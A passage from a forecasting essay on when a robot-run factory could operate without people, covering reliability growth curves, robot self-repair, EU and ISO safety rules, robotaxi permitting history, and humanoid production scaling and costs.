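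In a factory without human workers, robots would have to repair the robots that fail. Some faults appear only after long use. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that after a long time in the field, some robots began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had slowly flexed until crouching pulled a cable loose, and standing up pushed the cable back in, so the robot seemed fine again. New robots can also have faults. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that slightly more than 80% of Figure's new robots pass final inspection. The company makes each one do thousands of squats and shoulder presses to expose weak parts before delivery.

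For now, people maintain and repair robots. On a promotional page about its Proteus warehouse robots, Amazon describes technicians who clean camera lenses and replace wheels, and says it needs more technicians as the fleet grows.

### How to extrapolate reliability

A machine usually becomes more reliable as engineers find its weak parts and redesign them. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found that this improvement often follows a simple curve. Let T be the total hours that all the machines have run and N(T) the number of failures so far. The cumulative MTBF then grows as a power of T:

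T / N(T) = k × T^α

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope α. The cumulative figure includes early failures that engineers have since fixed, so the current MTBF is higher:

Current MTBF = (T / N(T)) / (1 − α)

Larry Crow later turned Duane's pattern into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, and engineers call it Crow-AMSAA. It treats failures as random events whose rate changes steadily with T. If n failures occurred at total running times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ, and the record ends at T, the estimated slope is

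α = 1 − n / Σ ln(T / tᵢ)

The model also gives a margin of error, which is wide when there are few failures.

A hypothetical fleet has 50 failures in its first 1,000 operating hours and 200 in its first 10,000. Its cumulative MTBF has risen from 20 to 50 hours, so α is about 0.4 and the current MTBF is 50/0.6, or about 83 hours. To reach a current MTBF of 200 hours, the fleet's total operating time T must grow by a factor of (200/83)^(1/0.4), or about 9. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would run the additional 79,000 hours in about 40 days.

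Large improvements take far more running time, and how much more depends heavily on the slope, which textbooks put at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for well-run development programmes.

| Slope α | Running time needed for a tenfold rise in MTBF |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 2,150 times the hours so far |
| 0.4 | About 320 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |

If the slope is 0.4, Agility would need about 20 million operating hours to make Digit ten times as reliable. The filing that Crowe describes projects 7,000 robots by 2030. Working 20 hours a day, they would together reach that total in about five months. A large fleet therefore helps reliability as well as output, provided that customers buy thousands of robots that aren't yet reliable.

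However, the calendar estimates are too optimistic, because engineers need months to trace each fault, design a better part and install it, no matter how many robots are running. In the 40-day example, few redesigned parts would have reached the robots. The estimates also don't account for wear. A hundred robots that have run for 800 hours each have 80,000 hours in total, but none has run long enough to show that a bearing fails at 5,000 hours. A forecaster should therefore track the hours on the oldest robots as well as the total, and start a new curve when the company releases a new model.

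### Robots that repair robots

Researchers have demonstrated several parts of a repair separately. IEEE Spectrum's *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves* describes how a University of Tokyo team got a robot to tighten its own screws in 2019. The robot got the position of every screw from a computer model and couldn't directly detect which ones were loose. New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots* shows a pair of arms called Aloha Unleashed replacing another robot's gripper.

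Damaged machines are harder to take apart because screws stick and parts are missing. eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* reports on work that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) presented in June 2026. The robot starts with a plan of how the parts should fit and move, checks what happens, and revises the plan when a part sticks or is missing. The team tried this on three products.

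A repair shop would have to find the fault, take the robot apart, fit a new part and test the result, thousands of times a year. These demonstrations suggest that each step is possible but give little evidence of how often the whole sequence would succeed.

Redesigning robots could make them easier to repair sooner than improving their hands will. If a forearm comes off with two large bolts and one plug, a clumsy robot can replace the whole forearm and leave the broken one to be repaired later. Lee's idea of redesigning machines to suit poor hands applies here too, and a robot factory can change the design of the robots it makes.

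### Does the cost of repair decide the date?

Lee thinks repair could remain an obstacle even after factories know how to build robots in large numbers. Cotra asked him whether yearly doubling in the production of good humanoid bodies would justify extrapolating the trend. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows. But he said a robot won't be economically viable if an elbow motor fails after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, however many the factory can make. Buyers can also choose a simpler machine that is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair.

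Agility's own figures support him on durability. Crowe reports from the filing that a customer would pay about $200,000 for the next Digit, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years at 20 hours a day, this comes to about $11 an hour, compared with Johnson's 2024 figure of $30 an hour for a human worker. If the robot lasted only one year, it would cost $35 an hour. The business case therefore depends on how long the robot lasts, which nobody has yet observed.

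Lee also suspects that living tissue may have an advantage that steel and plastic can't match. He told Cotra that aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody can build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A hand that heals itself may be similarly hard to build.

The opposing argument is that cheap, numerous robots don't need to last. Lee partly concedes this, saying that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could tolerate weekly breakdowns and constantly repair or replace them. Cotra responds by asking whether a great robot hand is beyond current knowledge or merely unprofitable. If it is only unprofitable, rising production should bring the price down.

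A low price can make up for a robot lasting only a year, but a robot that breaks down after a week has to be repaired. A $25,000 robot, a price that Interesting Engineering associates with Unitree and Tesla, would cost about $3.40 per working hour if it ran 20 hours a day for a year and its owner then threw it away. That is less than the $5.50 for a $200,000 robot that lasts five years, leaving out maintenance for both. If the cheaper robot instead ran around the clock and failed for good after Lee's one week, it would cost about $150 an hour.

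Having more robots also helps only when they fail at different times. IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* (2026) features researchers who made a modular robot more reliable by adding modules, although extra parts normally cause more failures. Working robots in a fleet can similarly cover for broken ones. But identical robots share design faults. If a circuit board like Agility's failed in every robot after the same number of steps, a thousand spares of the same age would not help much.

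Lee has the better argument about mass deployment, where robots have to compete on price with people and simpler machines. His argument is weaker for the first empty factory, which has no cost limit and makes its own spare parts. With no people there to make repairs, that factory can keep running only if its robots can fix nearly everything that breaks.

### An energy and repair estimate for the empty factory

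In this example, the cluster has 1,000 robot posts, including those for repair work, all filled around the clock, so its robots work 8.76 million hours a year. It normally makes 10,000 robots a year and can use 1,000 of them to replace robots that nobody on site can mend. Each breakdown takes 10 labour-hours.

| MTBF | Breakdowns a year | Repair share | Breakdowns the robots must be able to fix |
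|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 438,000 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 200 hours | 43,800 | 5% | 97.7% |
| 2,000 hours | 4,380 | 0.5% | 77% |

If robots broke down every 20 hours, repairing them would take up half of all robot work, not counting maintenance of other machines, and almost every repair would have to succeed. At 200 hours between breakdowns, the workload would be manageable, but the robots would still have to fix all but about one breakdown in 44. At 2,000 hours, they could fail at more than a fifth of repairs and replace the robots they couldn't fix.

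The ovens, presses and conveyors need care too. The rules in the example help here, since the run lasts only a year. The owner can overhaul everything just before the staff leave and fill a store with spare parts. (A factory that had to continue for decades couldn't rely on this.)

The estimate assumes that the robots will have the skill to do the rest of the physical work by January 2040, when the last people would have to leave. All the percentages in this table are assumptions.

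| MTBF by January 2040 | Chance of this MTBF | Chance that repairs then suffice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours or more | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 200 to 2,000 hours | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Less than 200 hours | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The contributions add up to 68%. Multiplying by the 95% chance that the site has adequate power all year gives an estimate of about 65% for energy and repair. The estimate would be lower without the assumption about skill, because a robot that can't clear a jammed conveyor probably can't replace a motor either.

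## Forecasting regulation and permission to operate

Robots that can do the work and keep themselves running still need permission to operate. Authorities, insurers and owners give this permission and can withdraw it. It depends heavily on the place, so the same robot could be allowed behind a factory fence years before it is allowed in a kitchen.

### Who might be standing next to the robot

In a closed factory, a fence keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the machines. In a shared workplace, the people nearby are adults whose employer can train them and is responsible for their safety. On a public road, people meet the robot without having agreed to, so authorities often require a permit. In a home, there may be a toddler on the floor and nobody to supervise. The manufacturer has to make the robot safe for whoever lives there, though no official inspects each home first.

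| Place | Permission needed | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed factory | Compliance with machine safety rules, and consent from the owner and insurer | Possible now, as FANUC's dark plant shows |
| Shared workplace | The same, plus evidence that the robot won't injure staff | Possible for some certified arms, but balancing robots have no standard of their own |
| Public road | Depends on the state or country, often a series of permits | Waymo operates in about 15 US cities |
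| Home | Compliance with product safety rules for untrained users | The standards for industrial robots don't apply |

### What European law requires

In the European Union, a robot manufacturer checks its machine against a list of safety requirements, declares that it complies and adds the CE mark. The EU does not license each robot individually. The present rules date from 2006. The new Machinery Regulation replaces them on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks.

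Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need an outside assessor, and two of them involve machine learning. They cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines that have such systems built in. A robot that folds shirts with a learned model but stops for people with a conventional circuit would avoid this requirement. If it relied on learned vision to notice the people, it would probably need the outside assessment. (There is room for argument about a network that stops learning before the robot is sold.)

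The detailed requirements in the European Union's Regulation suit a machine bolted to the floor better than one on two legs. A normal stop must end with the motors losing power. If the power supply fails, neither the machine's moving parts nor anything it is holding may fall. The machine must also be stable enough not to topple, but a humanoid collapses when its legs lose power. The Regulation does allow an "operational stop", in which the motors keep their power while the control system checks that the machine stays still. A humanoid could stand or crouch during such a stop, but its maker would still have to deal with a dead battery.

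These rules are easier to meet in an empty factory. Normally somebody must deliberately restart a machine after a stoppage, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard, and a restart would rarely be hazardous with nobody on site.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which can include the software that controls a robot if its failure would endanger people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for products. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies to products directly. Instead, the European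 Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

Manufacturers already sell robots legally under the 2006 rules, and the new dates add duties. A postponement therefore gives manufacturers more time, but missing standards make it harder for them to prove that they comply. Manufacturers asked for a delay to the Regulation's cybersecurity requirements for this reason in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). The AI Act's dates have already slipped once, so a forecaster should treat the remaining ones as provisional.

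### A standard for robots that can fall over

Standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, says companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. She spoke at a conference covered in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and ISO (2025), the international standards body, restricts the new edition to industrial settings without public access. Part 2 covers how companies install robots. Some robots can be certified to work without a safety fence. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its arm, which moves at up to 10 metres a second and adjusts its speed when it detects people nearby, is the first fast industrial arm with such a certificate. SGS, an outside testing firm, issued the certificate,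 but the claim to be first is the company's own.

No existing standard fully covers industrial robots that balance. According to the proposal for a new one, on the website of the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to any industrial robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels.

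ISO approved the project in May 2025, had a working draft the following month, and had sent a committee draft out for comment by June 2026. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, 36 months after approval, which she calls fast for a standard. With about a third of that time gone, the more than 120 experts involved, from 17 countries, still had to address the comments and get a final text through the national votes. Part 2, on installing these robots in workplaces, will follow separately.

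The draft does not cover homes, or work underground, in explosive atmospheres or with dangerous loads such as molten metal. Balancing robots in mines and foundries, which are essential to autonomous industry, would therefore need further rules.

However, companies can use humanoids without a standard. According to the same proposal, as circulated by the British trade association MTA, companies already use such machines. Figure's humanoids worked at BMW, and Agility's have worked at nine customer sites. A forecast that humanoids would stay out of factories until the standard appeared would already be wrong. An owner can also choose robots with a stable wheeled base, for which ISO is drafting a separate standard. The new standard should matter most where balancing robots work close to people.

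Safety standards for home robots are further behind. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, although a home robot with cameras needs protection from hackers as well as soft joints. Fewer also dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

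### China and the United States

The Chinese government is promoting humanoid robots while writing the rules for them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the industry ministry's draft plan for 2028. The standards would cover testing, grades of ability, an identification code for each robot, safety and social effects. The public comment period closed on 23 September 2026. In June, the ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies started a programme to bring humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand.

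China is therefore a plausible place for the first factory to run with no people inside, because its government sets the rules, wants the robots in use, and controls many of the companies that could host them. But the standards in the draft are only planned, and it is too early to tell which of them, if any, robots will have to meet before they can be sold.

In the United States, no federal agency approves a factory robot before use. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots and relies largely on employers' general duty to protect staff from recognised serious hazards. Industry standards provide the detail. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a three-part standard for industrial mobile robots, and the part on users' responsibilities dates from 2026. A factory owner can therefore install a robot first and deal with inspectors, insurers and lawsuits later.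 States mostly decide whether a driverless car needs a permit.

### How long robotaxi permits took

California is a good place to measure permission to operate driverless cars because the state grants it in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run cars with nobody at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

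| Stage in California | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Paid driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco | Not sought | June 2022 |
| Paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours | August 2023 | August 2023 |
| Suspension of all driverless permits | None | October 2023 |

Waymo took 57 months from the first stage to the third, and Cruise took 34. Officials caused only some of this delay. Both companies applied for the last permit in December 2022, and the commission decided about eight months later. The companies spent much of the remaining time improving the cars and collecting evidence. Waymo's regulatory delay was therefore shorter than 57 months, but longer than eight because it also had to get through the earlier stages.

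Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars complied with the law. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it got the last permit it needed in California. Forecasts for "the first US state" and for "California" would have needed very different dates.

Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had held its most recent permit for 75 days, and it never ran a driverless service again. Waymo kept its permits, though it has since lost access to the state's freeways.

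By October 2026, the two companies had run paid driverless services in California for a combined total of about 4.6 years, with one full suspension. That is a rate of about 22% a year for each company, but with only one event, the true rate could be below 1% or above 100%.

### Permission that comes and goes

Because authorities can withdraw permission, a forecaster needs the chance that it is in force on a given date as well as the cumulative probability that an authority has ever granted it. If P is the chance that permission is in force this year, g the yearly chance of getting it when it is absent, and s the yearly chance of losing it, then next year's chance is

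P′ = P × (1 − s) + (1 − P) × g

With g at 30% and s at 10%, the chance that permission is in force starts at zero, reaches 30% after one year and 48% after two, and approaches g / (g + s), or 75%. The chance that an authority has granted permission at least once keeps rising towards 100%.

Real forecasts also change suddenly when a scheduled decision arrives. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives ISO 25785-1 a 60% chance of being published on time in 2028. The forecaster thinks a certain carmaker has a 60% chance of letting humanoids work beside its staff by the end of that year if the standard is on time, and a 35% chance if it isn't. Today's forecast for the carmaker is therefore 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35%, or 50%. It will rise to 60% on the day the standard is published, or fall to 35% if ISO announces a delay. A serious injury at another carmaker could lower it further.

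### The first country and the last

The first permission anywhere comes on the earliest of many dates, and permission everywhere comes on the latest. If jurisdiction i has a probability Fᵢ of giving permission by some date, and the jurisdictions decide independently, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

P(all) = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

If five jurisdictions each have an independent 20% chance of giving permission within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance that all five do is 0.03%.

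| Event | Chance within one year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five gives permission | 67% | About 7 months |
| One particular jurisdiction gives permission | 20% | About 3 years |
| All five give permission | 0.03% | About 9 years |

Jurisdictions' decisions are correlated because they rely on the same ISO standards, see the same safety data from the same manufacturers, and hear about the same accidents. If each of five jurisdictions has a 35% chance of giving permission in a calm year and a 5% chance in a year with a bad accident, and the two kinds of year are equally likely, each still averages 20%. But the chance that at least one gives permission is 56%, compared with 67% if their decisions were independent, while the chance that all five do is about eight times higher, at 0.26%.

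When one jurisdiction refuses to allow a technology, it can help another to be first, but an accident in one tends to slow all of them. Uber's self-driving car tests are an example of both. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no permit, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests there and in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, and Arizona suspended the company's testing about a week later.

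### A couple of years, or much longer?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects rules and habits to delay the AI industry by a couple of years at most. In an exchange with her, Lee says he expects Waymo to need years to replace most human taxi drivers even though its technology works, partly because approval takes time (Cotra and Lee).

The robotaxi record is compatible with both views. A single decision took eight months, which fits Cotra's view, while the whole series of permits took years, as Lee would expect. Cotra and Lee also have different businesses in mind. Cotra is probably right about chip plants, because they have no passengers or pedestrians and their owners can choose which country to build them in.

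Companies can't move mines or power lines to avoid local regulation. An AI company that buys a slow supplier's mine still has to satisfy the mining inspectors. Local permits could therefore delay self-sufficient AI long after the chip plants run by themselves.

Neither the eight months nor the 57 is much evidence about deliberate limits, because the Californian officials were willing to approve cars they considered safe. Some people want to keep humans in the work even when the machines are safe. The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment until 2030. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both bills. Governments that share Cotra's concern about an AI takeover might also require that important factories be unable to run without people.

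A limit in one country would barely delay the first factory without human workers, since the owner could build it elsewhere. Delaying it by decades would require every country able to host it to block it. That would be hard to sustain if, as Forethought argues, the leader in robot production could gain a military advantage. However, one determined country is enough to delay the date when every country permits such factories.

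### A permission estimate for the empty factory

The cluster has no members of the public on site, needs no road permit and can be in any country, so the law is unlikely to be its main obstacle. This estimate assumes the robots can do the work and the repairs by January 2040. All the percentages are also assumptions.

The forecaster gives an 85% chance that governments will not have agreed on strict limits by then. The forecaster puts the chance that some suitable country would allow the run at 99% without such an agreement and 40% with one, which gives 90% overall.

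| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one suitable country allows the run | 90% |
| An owner and an insurer there agree to try it | 80% |
| Nobody halts the run during the year | 95% |
| All three | 68% |

The 95% figure implies fewer suspensions than robotaxis have had, because a robot that falls over in an empty building injures nobody. Fire or pollution could still lead the authorities to intervene, and the insurer could withdraw coverage.

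The 80% chance of finding a willing owner and insurer is the least certain of the three probabilities, because an owner who gets more output with a few technicians on site has little reason to send them home. If that chance were 50%, the overall estimate would fall from 68% to 43%. A government programme or a large prize for completing the run would probably raise the overall estimate more than any change to machinery law.

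## Forecasting how fast robots and factories can be built

A company that has a capable robot and permission to use it still has to build enough robots. Developers can copy software to a million machines in a day, but building the machines takes motors, gearboxes and batteries from other factories, which may have to expand first. The number of robots needed depends on the milestone. The invented factory needs fewer than 2,000, while the robot workforce Lee imagines would number at least 100 million.

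### How many robots factories make now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the production of five kinds of robot in 2025 and how fast it had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
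| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot output is growing fastest, but from a tiny base. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers use them for inspection and security. If every trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure they call much more speculative than the others.

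Other counts of humanoid robots for 2025 are similar. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) also gives 16,000. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports nearly 18,000 from the research firm IDC. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports about 13,000 from Omdia.

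The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart. The table uses Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) and three counts from news reports. *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry committee's.

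| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Growth in a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 275% | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% | 6 months |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% | 5 months |
| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000, from China alone | – | – |

The committee's total is almost twice Counterpoint's, probably because the two define "humanoid" differently. The doubling times agree much better than the totals, provided that each is calculated from a single source's figures. Comparing Omdia's 2025 figure with twice the committee's half-year figure would give a doubling time of 4.6 months, which no single source's figures support.

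Growth may have slowed a little later in the year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figures of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the last quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months since 2025. The six-month trend would give 64,000. The two totals are close enough to count the Epoch estimate as a success, at least over one year.

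Other people's predictions for 2026 did worse. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* implies about 28,000 Chinese humanoids for the year, based on the 14,400 shipped in 2025 according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). By Counterpoint's count, Chinese makers passed 28,000 within nine months. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), but it shipped only about 14,000 in the first nine months.

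Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of the half-year's shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots, and IT之家 adds that most industrial projects are still trials. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses took more than 70% of shipments, which is compatible with Counterpoint's estimate if robots rented out for shows count as commercial. Demand from theme parks and laboratories is limited, so the trend won't last unless the robots become more useful.

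### What happens when demand jumps

A robot that could do most manual jobs would cause a demand shock, a sudden rise in demand that makes producers expand faster than before. Denain and Rivière looked at how much faster production grew in earlier shocks. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means annual output doubled every year. The last column divides the growth factor after the shock by the one before it.

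| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

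They use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the cases they consider most comparable. This range excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Four-legged robots, with a doubling time of 10 months, grow by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every 7 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives about 5, or a doubling every 5 months. Arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

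Denain and Rivière assume that growth in humanoid production first slows to a doubling every 9 months, so that output is about 200,000 a year when a shock arrives at the end of 2027. Three years of wartime speed-up would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year. To reach the upper figure, output would have to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, faster than in any case in the table. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks. But no government or company has ever had a product that could replace most manual labour, and they say they can't tell whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

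### Factories and gearboxes

In the second half of their study, they examine what would limit production. They think that with unlimited money, a robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China, where 10 to 12 months is normal, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted one in Louisville in 8 to 10 months.

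One estimate of the factory space robots need is based on Agility's plant, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Discounting that target by 40% gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 very large Tesla plants, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its plant, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean almost 800,000 people across all 20 plants. Larger factories usually need fewer people per robot, but even the top of the estimated range assumes about a sevenfold saving, which is a lot to assume.

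Most parts are plentiful. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year. The scarce part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for turning force, so that a small, fast motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Epoch's parts list has 6 planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips, and 4 cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. If humanoid output doubled every 6 or 7 months, it would reach that limit in 2028.

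The real ceiling today is lower, because other industries buy reducers too. Complex hands could lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has around 50 actuators per hand, and robots that complex might need at least three times as many reducers. But building more gearbox plants would raise the ceiling. Makers must work to tolerances of micrometres, which is demanding but doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière regard a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums, and think a demand shock could increase output 10- to 30-fold.

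From this they derive ranges for the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030 if the shock comes at the end of 2027.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

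The study's figures are not forecasts for 2030, because they depend on robots being able to do most manual work by the end of 2027, which is earlier than the skill estimates above would allow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), which makes no such assumption, forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million. The study is more useful for estimating delay. Whenever demand jumps, it would take about three years to reach several million humanoids a year, and much of the first year would be spent building factories.

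### How the date depends on the doubling time

The formula for halving error rates also works for doubling output. If output doubles every d years, growing from Q₀ to Q₁ robots a year takes d × log₂(Q₁ / Q₀) years. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million a year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | 2030 |
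| 9 months | 7.0 years | 2032 |
| 12 months | 9.3 years | 2034 |
| 18 months | 13.9 years | 2039 |
| 24 months | 18.6 years | 2044 |

The starting count makes little difference by comparison. Starting from IDC's 18,000 instead of Omdia's 13,000 removes less than half a doubling, which shortens the forecast by 3 months at the fastest pace in the table and 11 months at the slowest.

A constant doubling time is an assumption, and growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each one takes 15% longer than the last, output reaches 10 million a year in almost 9 years instead of 4.6. IDC's forecast implies a sharper slowdown. It has output growing from about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030, which means doubling only every 15 months. Forecasters who agree on today's figures can therefore still defend any date in the table.

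### Wright's law and the price of a robot

Demand depends on price, and prices tend to fall as factories gain experience. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a roughly constant share each time the total number built doubled. People now apply Wright's law to the cost of many products. If X is cumulative output, meaning all the units ever made, and r is the share by which cost falls with each doubling, then

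C(X) = C(X₀) × (1 − r)^log₂(X / X₀)

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, notes from early 2025 on the economics of robots, Benjamin Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 and assumes it falls 20% each time production doubles, the rate for solar power. He found estimates from 5% to 40% for other industries. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in production, a robot would cost about $60,000 at the 5% rate and about $600 at the 40% rate.

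| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 20% | $11,000 |
| 40% | $600 |

Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall below the middle figure, to $1,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material of a car. If the parts for fine movement stay difficult to make, he puts it at $2,000. Even a $10,000 robot that worked non-stop for three years would cost only 40 cents an hour before maintenance and electricity. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance. A commenter on his notes, *How quickly could robots scale up*, on the forum LessWrong calculates from the upkeep of cars that maintaining a machine in constant use would cost more than twice its purchase price a year. At that rate the robot would cost about $3 an hour, still far less than a worker in a rich country.

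The starting price is less certain than it appears in the table. IDC's figures for 2025, $440 million for nearly 18,000 robots, come to about $24,000 each. Many of those robots are small, and the average price can fall because makers sell more small ones, even if production gets no more efficient. Wright's law also applies to each part separately. Factories have already made tens of millions of gearboxes, so it takes far more robots to double cumulative gearbox output than to double cumulative humanoid output, and gearbox prices will fall more slowly.

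Forecasting robot prices with Wright's law is also circular, because prices fall if output grows, and output grows if people want robots at the current price. A forecaster can use the law to estimate what a robot might cost after ten million sales, but not to predict whether those sales will happen.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that human workers run the factories. They leave the effect of robots building robots to later work, because it would begin only once many capable robots were already in use. Autonomous industry depends on this effect, and a short formula shows how strong it could be.

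Suppose that each robot works H hours a year. It spends a share u of those hours on repairing robots, the repair share from the section on energy and repair, and a share s of the rest on making robots and everything that goes into them. Each robot then contributes H·s·(1 − u) hours of building a year. If a new robot takes B labour-hours across the whole supply chain, dividing by B gives the number of new robots per existing robot. Meanwhile, robots wear out. One that lasts for L working hours lasts L/H years, so a share H/L of the fleet has to retire each year. Subtracting the losses gives

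Yearly growth = H·s·(1 − u)/B − H/L

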